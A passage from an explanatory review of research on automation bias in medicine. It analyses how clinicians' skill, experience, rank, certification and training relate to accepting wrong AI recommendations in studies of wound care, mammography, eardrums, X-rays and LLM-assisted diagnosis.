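| Physician | −0.091 | −0.164 to −0.017 | 9 points lower than for a nurse |
| Female | −0.079 | −0.149 to −0.010 | 8 points lower than for a man |
| Perceived benefit | +0.025 | +0.007 to +0.043 | 2.5 points higher for each point on the scale |
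| Age | below 0.001 | −0.003 to +0.003 | None |

Diagnostic performance has the largest coefficient, but it measures the difference between someone who got every image wrong and someone who got every image right, and few real colleagues are that far apart. A nurse would have to get three more of the six images right to match the difference associated with a certificate. Perceived benefit has the smallest coefficient of the five that matter, but going from the lowest possible rating to the highest is associated with a difference of 15 percentage points, more than the difference for the certificate.

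Two imaginary reviewers illustrate how the factors add up. One is a male nurse without a certificate who got three of the six images right on his own and likes the system. The other is a female physician with a certificate who got all six right on her own and doubts that the system is much use.

| | Male nurse | Female physician |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Diagnostic performance | −0.124 (3 of 6 right) | −0.247 (6 of 6 right) |
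| Perceived benefit | +0.150 (rating of 6) | +0.075 (rating of 3) |
| Certificate | 0 | −0.125 |
| Profession | 0 | −0.091 |
| Gender | 0 | −0.079 |
| Predicted false agreement rate | 63% | 13% |

Out of every 100 wrong recommendations, the nurse would accept about 63 and the physician about 13. Of that difference of about 50 points, diagnostic performance and the certificate account for about 12 each, and the other three factors account for between 7 and 9 each.

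The predictions are averages for each kind of person, and individuals vary a great deal around them. The six factors together explain 23.8% of the variance in the false agreement rate. Much of the rest is probably chance, though other factors may also matter, as the team suggests. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so one careless answer could move their rate by 33 points. If all 210 people had had the same 39% chance of accepting each wrong recommendation, chance alone would have given their rates a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 28 points. The actual figure was about 24. It can be lower than 28 because some images were probably harder than others and because "not sure" answers pull rates towards the middle. Explaining nearly a quarter of the variance is quite good for such a noisy measure, but three images are too few for a hospital to identify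 the reviewers most prone to accepting wrong recommendations.

### Why physicians and nurses look alike in the averages

Physicians accepted only 1.9 points fewer wrong recommendations than nurses on average, but the difference in the regression is 9.1 points. Both figures can be correct because the regression compares physicians with nurses who have the same training, skill, gender and opinion of the system, while the plain averages don't adjust for these characteristics. If the nurses in the sample had more of the characteristics associated with rejecting wrong advice, that would explain why the difference in averages is so much smaller.

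The most likely such characteristic is the wound-care certificate, though this is an inference because the team does not report how many people in each profession held one. Gender may also have contributed if a larger share of nurses than physicians were women. For example, the sample's totals of 90 certificates and 120 women would fit if 56% of the nurses and 21% of the physicians were certified, and 70% of the nurses and 35% of the physicians were women. The nurses' extra certificates would then lower their average by about 4.4 points, and their higher share of women would lower it by about 2.8. Together these would shrink a 9.1-point gap to roughly 2 points, almost exactly what the team observed. The certificate alone could explain the whole change only if nurses held about 85 of the 90.

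The plain averages are the relevant comparison for a hospital deciding whether its existing nurses or physicians should review maceration recommendations, and they give it little reason to prefer physicians. The adjusted figure is relevant when choosing between a nurse and a physician with the same training. The team suggests that physicians may question recommendations more critically, doubt their own diagnoses less or regard AI as subordinate to their expertise, but it did not measure any of these attitudes.

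### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

Each image had only two possible answers, macerated or not, so anyone who misread one of the three images with a wrong recommendation necessarily agreed with the AI. Participants who ignored the recommendations and guessed would have had a false agreement rate of about 50%. As with the Kronoberg ECGs, some of the errors on these images would have happened without the AI, but we can't tell how many because no control arm judged the same three images unaided. Participants' scores on the unaided task measure their general skill, but the published results do not show who would have misread those three images.

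In a later study by the same researchers, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 German clinicians judged 30 wound images without any AI. They were right 79.3% of the time and wrong about 21% of the time. A rough comparison with the 39% false agreement in the earlier experiment suggests that about half of it would have happened without AI advice.

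The comparison is more revealing when it separates people with and without a relevant qualification:

| | Errors without AI, 2025 study | False agreement rate, 2024 experiment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant qualification | 26.8% | 45.8% | 19 points |
| Relevant qualification | 15.0% | 29.1% | 14 points |

In the 2024 experiment, certified participants had a false agreement rate almost 17 points lower than the others. About 12 of those points match the gap between the groups without AI, leaving only about five that could reflect a difference in how they respond to wrong advice. On these numbers, certified clinicians accept fewer wrong recommendations mainly because they are better at recognising maceration, and only slightly, if at all, because they are warier of the AI.

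This comparison is rough because the 2025 study also counted dermatologists as qualified and used clear cases on which a panel of wound experts had agreed unanimously. If the 2024 images were harder, people would have misread more of them without AI, and the AI would have caused less of the false agreement than it appears from the table.

The coefficient for diagnostic performance has the same ambiguity, because skilled participants would have agreed with fewer wrong recommendations even if everyone had ignored the AI. If everyone had ignored it and six images were enough to measure skill exactly, each extra point of unaided accuracy would have lowered the false agreement rate by one point, giving a coefficient of about −1. The actual coefficient of −0.247 is much weaker, partly because following the AI makes people's answers depend less on their own skill, and partly because six images measure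 skill poorly, which biases the coefficient towards zero. Because of this poor measurement, the certificate's coefficient may include some of the effect of skill that the six images missed.

There is also some doubt about which recommendations were wrong. Experts at two university hospitals had assessed the images beforehand, but no simple objective test can confirm their answers. In the 2025 study, agreement among the 481 clinicians was only fair, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement). Even the qualified clinicians reached only 0.53, although the images were unusually clear. A few of the "false" agreements in the 2024 experiment might therefore have been defensible readings of a borderline wound.

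### Cause and effect

The team could not randomly assign profession, gender or certification. People who sign up for a wound-care course may already be more careful or more interested in wounds than colleagues who don't, so the 12.5 points do not predict what would happen if a hospital sent everyone on the course. The participants were also volunteers, and 37% of those who started did not give complete answers. The results may well be missing people who found the task tedious and who might have accepted recommendations more readily.

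Perceived benefit may even be a result of false agreement rather than a cause, because participants rated the system after using it. Those who had spotted the three wrong recommendations out of six had good reason to call it ineffective, while those who had accepted all three had seen no sign of trouble. A link between high ratings and false agreement would therefore appear even if opinions about the AI had no influence on anyone's decisions. The final report of ZIEL, the research project on chronic wounds behind the experiment, calls the score "expected benefit" and notes that participants rated it very high, but a rating given after the task is a poor measure of what people expected beforehand.

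The experiment could overstate or understate false agreement in practice. Its recommendations were wrong half the time, whereas the project's best maceration classifier was right on up to 77% of 458 images, according to ZIEL. Frequent errors may have made some participants more cautious, but nobody had warned them about errors, and they had only a photograph to judge from. At the bedside, a nurse can touch the skin, look under the dressing, ask how long it has been on and call a colleague over.

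The team had no hypothesis about gender and was surprised to find a difference. Women's false agreement rate was 10 points lower than men's in the plain averages and 8 points lower in the regression, with a confidence interval from 1 to 15 points. The team suggests that women may approach diagnosis differently or be more critical of AI recommendations, but the experiment tested neither idea. A better ability to recognize maceration is unlikely to explain the difference, because the regression adjusts for diagnostic performance, and men and women in the 2025 study were about equally accurate without AI, at 80.6% and 79.0%.

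Chance is a more serious possibility. The gender result had the weakest statistical support of the five significant factors, and an unexpected finding needs stronger evidence than a predicted one. Even if the result is real, gender would be a bad basis for choosing reviewers, because a difference between group averages reveals very little about a particular man or woman. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, a conference poster by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, lists diagnostic performance, certified training and being a physician among the characteristics of clinicians who resist wrong AI output, but does not list gender.

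### The 2026 analysis

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses, six from each. The task was again to judge maceration, first without help and then with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong.

The two samples probably overlap, perhaps almost completely, so agreement between the two analyses should not count as independent confirmation until the team clarifies this. The ZIEL report describes one large online survey, which 333 people started and 210 finished, and which the researchers used for several parts of the project. The 223 people in the newer analysis could be the same 210 plus 13 whose answers were complete enough to include. The newer analysis includes work experience and trust in AI, which the 2024 paper does not list among its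 questions. This is some evidence that the surveys were separate, but a survey used for several parts of a project may well have contained more questions than one short paper mentions. The 2026 abstract gives no recruitment dates to settle the question.

The 2026 paper is still useful because it measures how often people were right across all six decisions, whereas the 2024 paper measured only how often they agreed with the three wrong recommendations. The most important factor was whether the recommendation was correct, with an odds ratio of 10.

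Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A clinician who is right 80% of the time has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of a right decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one. The abstract incorrectly describes this as a right decision being ten times as likely. A clinician who is right 61% of the time, roughly the rate for the 2024 participants when the AI was wrong, has odds of about 1.56. Multiplying these by ten gives 15.6, which corresponds to being right 94% of the time, or about one and a half times as often.

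Here are all the significant factors, with what each would do to a clinician who starts at 61%:

| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation instead of a wrong one | 10.0 | 94% |
| High unaided diagnostic performance | 2.44 | 79% |
| Longer work experience | 1.89 | 75% |
| Female | 1.55 | 71% |
| Relevant formal qualification | 1.40 | 69% |

Trust in AI, age, profession and healthcare sector had no significant effect.

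The odds ratio of 10 compares accuracy after correct and wrong recommendations, rather than accuracy with and without the AI. The 481 clinicians who worked without AI were right 79% of the time, which is between the 94% for correct recommendations and the 61% for wrong ones. If the 223 clinicians who used the AI would also have been right about 79% of the time without it, correct recommendations raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 18. With equal numbers of both, the two effects would almost cancel out. This fits Kücking and colleagues' finding that introducing the AI had no clear overall effect on accuracy.

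The experiment may not have measured the ratio precisely. The 2024 paper does not mention rotating the wrong recommendations among the images, so perhaps every participant saw wrong advice on the same three. If the 2026 data have the same structure, some of the effect could come from those three images being harder to read. Adding more participants would not fix this, because the comparison would still be between three images and three others.

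The two analyses seem to conflict on profession, since being a physician was associated with less false agreement in 2024 but made no significant difference in 2026. Both results would make sense if physicians were just more sceptical of the AI. Suppose physicians reject ten more of every hundred wrong recommendations than nurses do, and also ten more of every hundred right ones. They would do better in an analysis of wrong recommendations alone, but no better in one that includes equal numbers of both. Similarly, people who trust the AI are more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so trust could strongly influence their decisions without visibly changing their overall accuracy. To test this, the team would have to report how profession and trust affected decisions separately for right and wrong recommendations.

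Scepticism alone cannot explain the results for skill, experience, qualification and gender, because all four were associated with higher accuracy across all six decisions. Unaided ability to recognise maceration is one obvious explanation, but it fits experience and gender less well, because neither predicted the 481 clinicians' accuracy without AI.

Busch and colleagues call a relevant professional qualification the strongest safeguard against wrong AI output. The 2024 regression partly supports this, because the certificate had the largest effect when the factors were compared on a common scale. In the 2026 analysis, qualification had the smallest odds ratio of any significant factor and only just reached significance (p = 0.049). That analysis also controlled for unaided performance, so any benefit of a qualification that comes from helping clinicians recognise maceration would partly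 appear in the effect of unaided performance instead.

The poster also repeats the 2024 paper's conclusion that the clinicians who could gain most from AI are the most vulnerable to its errors. They plausibly do have the most to gain, since clinicians without a relevant qualification misread more images alone and correct advice could fix more of their mistakes. The 2024 experiment shows that uncertified clinicians also accept more wrong advice, but its published results do not report how much each group gained from correct advice. Without that figure, we cannot tell whether an AI of a given accuracy would leave the less qualified clinicians better or worse off.

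## Diagnostic skill, experience and professional status

Clinicians with a wound-care certificate accepted fewer wrong recommendations in the German experiment, apparently in large part because they were better at recognising maceration. Many other studies have compared "experts" with "novices", but researchers use "expert" to mean at least four things: skill, measured as unaided accuracy on the task; years of experience; specialisation in the relevant field; and professional rank, such as being a physician rather than a nurse.

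Diagnostic skill, experience and professional status often go together, but not always. In the Swedish study of children's eardrums, medical students diagnosed 64% of the photographs correctly without AI, and physicians with up to five years of experience did no better, at 61%. Hedman and colleagues point out that clinical experience does not necessarily include much practice in examining eardrums.

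Experts might accept fewer wrong recommendations for three reasons. They may make fewer mistakes, so their answers match the AI's mistakes less often. They may be better at noticing when a recommendation doesn't fit the evidence. Or they may be more confident about disagreeing, which is the least useful of the three because clinicians who disagree more readily will also reject more correct recommendations.

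Skilled clinicians make fewer mistakes of their own by definition, and they should also notice more of the AI's mistakes, since both depend on reading the same image or record. Specialisation should help in the same way within the specialty, and much less outside it. Years of experience build skill if the clinician spent them on the relevant task, but they may build confidence either way. Rank doesn't make anyone better at reading an image, so if two clinicians have the same skill and training, rank could affect their answers only through confidence or through whether they are used to making the final decision.

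### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

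| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion, they rated between five and six correctly, while the inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly. That gap of 26 percentage points is large compared with the variation within each group, with standard deviations of 9 and 14 points. The moderately experienced radiologists scored only five points higher than the inexperienced ones, so moderate experience seems to have given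 little protection. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct. But a reader who follows correct suggestions will look skilled whatever their ability, so this doesn't show that the three groups were equally skilled. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without AI. The very experienced radiologists might have resisted the wrong suggestions better, or might just have found those 12 mammograms easier. As in the eardrum study, the figures give only an upper limit on false agreement, which is 80% for the inexperienced group and 55% for the very experienced.

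The same problem affects the pooled estimate in *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a conference poster that combines five studies. Its overall odds ratio is 4.89 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). This doesn't measure how often radiologists follow wrong recommendations, though the poster presents it as evidence that they do so at high rates. For Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, the odds of a right answer were 15.57 times as high with correct suggestions as with wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 5.6 for the very experienced group. If the pooled figure makes the same comparison, a radiologist who is right 80% of the time with correct advice would be right about 45% of the time with wrong advice. Some of that drop would probably occur without AI, because AI errors tend to be on harder cases.

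A newer experiment found a smaller gap. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan tested six breast radiologists on 200 mammograms. The team shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. When the AI's rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases, and the two most experienced in 30.0%. The difference is seven cases out of 60, and with only two radiologists in each group, it could easily reflect individual habits.

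Long experience also failed to protect the ten NHS screening readers in the eye-tracking study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). They had a median of 14 years' experience, but did much worse with AI than without it on the cancers it missed. However, the AI's false alarms didn't mislead them. On 14 normal cases that the AI had flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. In one of these cases, included in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so when the AI had marked three areas.

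The readers saw the same mammograms six weeks apart, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. Still, the contrast between false alarms and missed cancers makes sense. Experienced readers can examine a spot the AI has marked and judge whether the mark is right, but nothing prompts them to look where the AI has missed a cancer. Experience may therefore protect better against errors of commission than against errors of omission.

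### Fewer mistakes or better resistance

To find out why experts do better when the AI is wrong, researchers need to know how the same groups perform on the same cases without AI. Three studies report this.

In the eardrum study, three of the 21 suggestions were wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* had 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, sometimes on a harmless variation in the shape of an artery.

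The table covers only the cases the AI got wrong. For the brain scans, it gives the share of readings in which the reader rated the scan unremarkable.

| Task | Group | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrums | Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 |
| | Physicians, up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | −16 |
| | Physicians, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 |
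| | Physicians, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 |
| X-rays | Students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| | Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| Brain scans | Inexperienced | 63% | 23% | −40 |
| | Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% | −13 |
| | Very experienced | 63% | 63% | 0 |

Without AI, the three groups read the brain scans about equally well. The very experienced readers resisted the false marks, while the inexperienced readers gave up most of their correct ratings. Fewer initial mistakes alone can't explain this difference. This is the clearest evidence that experience can change how people respond to wrong advice, although each group contributed only 30 readings.

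The eardrum results suggest the opposite. With wrong advice, the most experienced physicians' accuracy lead over the students fell from 21 points to 19, and they lost slightly more accuracy than any other group. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these physicians "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

That conclusion seems to rest on a ratio the researchers call automation bias: the number of right answers people gave up after a wrong suggestion, divided by the number they kept. The ratio was 1.4 for the students and 0.9 for the most experienced physicians. A ratio below 1 means only that people kept more right answers than they gave up. The most experienced physicians gave up about 47% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the students about 58%. Those percentages come from roughly 57 and 77 decisions about just three photographs, so the difference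 could be due to chance.

By a similar calculation, when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the most experienced physicians switched to the right answer about 60% of the time and the students about 48%. The physicians were more receptive than the students to correct suggestions and, if anything, less receptive to wrong ones, whereas confidence alone would have made them less receptive to both. This suggests that they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but most of their advantage on the three misleading photographs came from knowing more about eardrums.

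The X-ray results fall between the two. Qualified radiographers started about ten points ahead of the students and lost about five points less when the AI was wrong. They reported changing their minds after 19% of the AI's diagnoses, against 33% for the students, yet gained slightly more accuracy when the AI was right (14.7 points against 13.0). This again looks like better judgement about when to switch. However, students made only 53 final decisions in the cases where the AI was wrong, and radiographers only 39. The published percentages also give each examination equal weight. If every decision counts equally instead, students lost about six points and radiographers about four, and most of the difference disappears.

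### Noticing errors and being willing to disagree

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether experienced clinicians notice the AI's errors. The researchers gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. They randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of the reports, so that for each case half saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one.

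Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the risk estimate was correct but only 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Junior residents' accuracy dropped most in cancer cases, from 92% with a correct estimate to 48% with one that was wrongly low.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating by senior residents was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for junior residents. The senior residents could evidently tell which estimates were wrong, while the junior residents could do so only vaguely.

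The task was fairly easy because every wrong estimate differed from the correct one by at least 33 percentage points, and the report already described the scan findings, so nobody had to find a lesion. The errors in Pesapane's study were much subtler, and experience made less difference there. Expertise may protect clinicians better against glaring errors than against plausible ones, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. It is also unclear whether specialised practice or additional general training helped the residents, because all the senior ones had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

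Some evidence does point to confidence as a factor. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real cases, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

| | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 0 of 4 decisions right | 11 of 16 right (69%) |
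| Training completed | 4 of 6 right (67%) | 9 of 16 right (56%) |

The fully trained clinicians did better when the software was wrong but worse when it was right, as one would expect if they generally trusted themselves more. They were also more confident in their decisions, with or without the software. Leroy and colleagues describe the clinicians' attitude as a productive scepticism that could sometimes become excessive.

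That reading is plausible, but so few decisions can't establish it. All four right answers given against wrong suggestions came from trained clinicians, but this would happen about one time in 14 even if training made no difference. Only two cases had wrong suggestions, and in one the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw that case with the software got it right. The trained clinicians' lower score with correct suggestions reflects a difference of only two decisions.

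The reasons clinicians give for changing their minds also suggest that self-doubt plays a part. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents could revise their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Looking again at an overlooked spot still involves checking the image, but a resident who feels surer merely because the AI agrees has learned nothing new from the image and may be less inclined to look again.

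### Experts across many studies

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI, each with at least 30 participants. Researchers had examined expertise more often than any other factor, usually defining it by years of experience or level of training. Eleven studies tested whether expertise was related to how often clinicians followed the AI's advice. Experts followed it less often in four, and the other seven found no clear relation. But both studies that looked separately at wrong advice found that experts were less likely to follow it.

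These results need not conflict, because how often a clinician agrees with an AI overall may not show how they respond when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Overall agreement | False agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 66 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78% | 60% |
| Expert | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 30% |

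A study that recorded only overall agreement would find no relation with expertise, even though the novice accepts twice as many errors. The seven studies are therefore weak evidence that expertise makes no difference to false agreement. The evidence that it does is also weak, because it comes from only two studies. One of them, the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, had no unaided group, so the radiologists may have done better than the other physicians simply because they read X-rays better.

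Jackson and colleagues' explanation is that experts trust AI less and are therefore slower to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. This protects them from its errors but also makes them miss some of its help. They consider this reasonable overall, since experts usually have less to gain. They also cite two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, and one in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, the evidence on who gains from AI is mixed. Nine studies found that it improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

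In the largest radiology study of this question, experience did not predict how much AI helped. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability that each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fractured rib, was present. The researchers measured error as the distance between each estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated how much AI reduced it.

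The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but their backgrounds didn't predict which. Yu and colleagues tested years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools as predictors, separately and together. When all three were combined, the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for those predicted to benefit less.

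Measured skill was no better at predicting how much radiologists benefited from AI, and Yu and colleagues identified a measurement problem that could affect other studies. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray because of a momentary lapse will probably do better when rereading it with AI, even if the AI contributes nothing. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and the AI's effect, unlucky readers will look like weak readers whom the AI helped. Analysed this way, the data showed a strong link, with each extra point of unaided error accompanied by about 0.3 points of extra benefit. When Yu and colleagues used separate sets of X-rays to measure skill and benefit, the link was no longer statistically significant. The German wound-care experiment avoided this problem by measuring skill on separate images.

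Yu's result averages over all the AI's predictions, most of which were good, so it doesn't show that experts and novices are equally vulnerable to wrong advice. Predictions that were off by more than 80 points increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points on average, but only 371 assessments involved an AI error that large, compared with about 176,000 in which the AI was off by less than 20. Even if experienced radiologists had resisted the worst errors much better than their colleagues, the overall averages would hardly have changed.

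The radiologists who were most accurate alone were generally still the most accurate with AI. Average error with AI was about 8 points for those with the lowest unaided error and about 15 for those with the highest. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior clinicians with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. A hospital that wants accurate final decisions therefore still has good reason to choose skilled reviewers, even if AI improves their work no more than anyone else's.

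Testing clinicians on the task is the most reliable way to choose them. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on a set of cases that resembles the hospital's own patients. The test should include enough of the AI's errors to measure false agreement, because a short set of typical cases would contain very few. Job titles and years of service are easier to look up, but they can be poor guides to skill. In the eardrum study, students did as well as qualified physicians.

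### Professional rank

Few studies can isolate the effect of rank, because people of different ranks usually differ in training as well. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by only 10 points among physicians, but physicians also have longer medical training. The autism study compared trainees with fully trained clinicians, who differ in rank, knowledge and experience. Little research covers clinicians other than doctors. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only three recruited nurses and three recruited advanced practice providers, the group that includes nurse practitioners.

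The wound-care regression comes closest to isolating the effect of rank. Physicians accepted about 9 points fewer wrong recommendations than nurses with the same measured skill and certification, although the later analysis of overall accuracy found no significant effect of profession. Some of that difference may still reflect knowledge, because six photographs and one certificate measure only part of what a clinician knows. Rank might have a modest effect of its own, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for skill. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists did better than other physicians. Rank as a physician can't explain that result, since all the participants were physicians, and knowledge of chest X-rays is the more obvious reason.

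If rank does have an effect, deference to seniors could be part of the explanation. Nurses and junior doctors often work where a senior colleague makes the final decision. They may get used to giving way when that colleague disagrees, and treat an AI as if it had the same authority. Physicians, who are more used to making the final decision, would then find it easier to overrule the AI.

The available evidence doesn't support the explanation that clinicians follow advice mainly because of the adviser's standing, but it doesn't rule it out. In Gaube's study, labelling advice as coming from "an experienced radiologist" rather than an AI made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. All the participants were physicians, though, and deference might be stronger among nurses.

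Radiologists in a Swedish screening programme gave more weight to a fellow radiologist's opinion than to an AI's. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, DOTmed reports, an AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. The radiologists called back for further tests 4.6% of the women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that reliance on a second opinion depended partly on whether it came from the AI or a fellow radiologist. This is evidence that radiologists defer to colleagues, or at least trust them, but not that they defer to seniors. It also suggests that clinicians who defer to people won't necessarily defer to an AI in the same way.

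The wound-care participants answered an online survey with no senior colleague involved, so any deference would have been a habit carried over from work. A direct test of deference would recruit nurses and physicians with the same certificate and similar scores on a long unaided test. Both groups would see the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, each randomly attributed to an AI, a colleague of their own rank or a senior physician. If nurses accepted more wrong recommendations than physicians only when these were attributed to a senior physician, they would be deferring to seniority. If they did so whatever the source, a general reluctance to trust their own judgement would be the better explanation.

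## Training in the clinical task and training about AI

Hospitals can't give every review to their most skilled specialists, so they need to know whether training would give other clinicians some of the same protection. For example, training for doctors who use the ECG program in Kronoberg could take three forms. In a course on reading ECGs, they would learn to recognise atrial fibrillation themselves. In a lecture about the program, they would learn that it often mistakes extra heartbeats for this disorder. In a practice session, they would read tracings that the program had labelled, sometimes wrongly, and learn afterwards which errors they had accepted.

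Each of these should change a different part of the review. The course should make doctors' own judgement more accurate, so that they notice when a label is wrong. The lecture should teach them when to check a label and what to look for, though it won't help anyone who can't recognise a P wave. The practice session should make doctors more likely to check, because a label they trusted will already have misled them.

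### Training in the clinical task

In the German experiment, clinicians with a wound-care certificate accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but they had chosen to take the course, so the training may not explain the difference. Practice seems to improve diagnosis without AI. In *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, 1,066 students at five North American medical schools worked through up to 20 simulated patients each and received individual feedback. They misdiagnosed 20.1% of the 12,400 cases overall, but made fewer misdiagnoses as they practised, and their scores for justifying a diagnosis rose by 72%. The study was observational, so ordinary teaching over the same period may explain some of the improvement. It also did not test how the students responded to AI advice.

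Better diagnosis should still lower the false agreement rate, because people who make fewer mistakes will share fewer of the AI's. Unlike general scepticism, it doesn't lead them to reject more correct advice.

People with little clinical knowledge are poorly equipped to check an AI's explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to answer diagnostic questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations reduced accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that the students who read misleading explanations tended to be confident whether or not they were right.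 A general warning to double-check the AI would not have given them the medical knowledge to do so.

### The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All the physicians had already completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

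Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's unmodified recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

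| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The second score covers only each participant's first-choice diagnosis. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a scale of 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one. Because reasonable alternatives earn partial credit, 76.1% isn't the share of cases that participants got right.

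These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss came from the cases with planted errors, where it would have been about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. If 30% of the physicians never looked at the flawed advice, the loss among those who did was larger, perhaps 40 points for reasoning.

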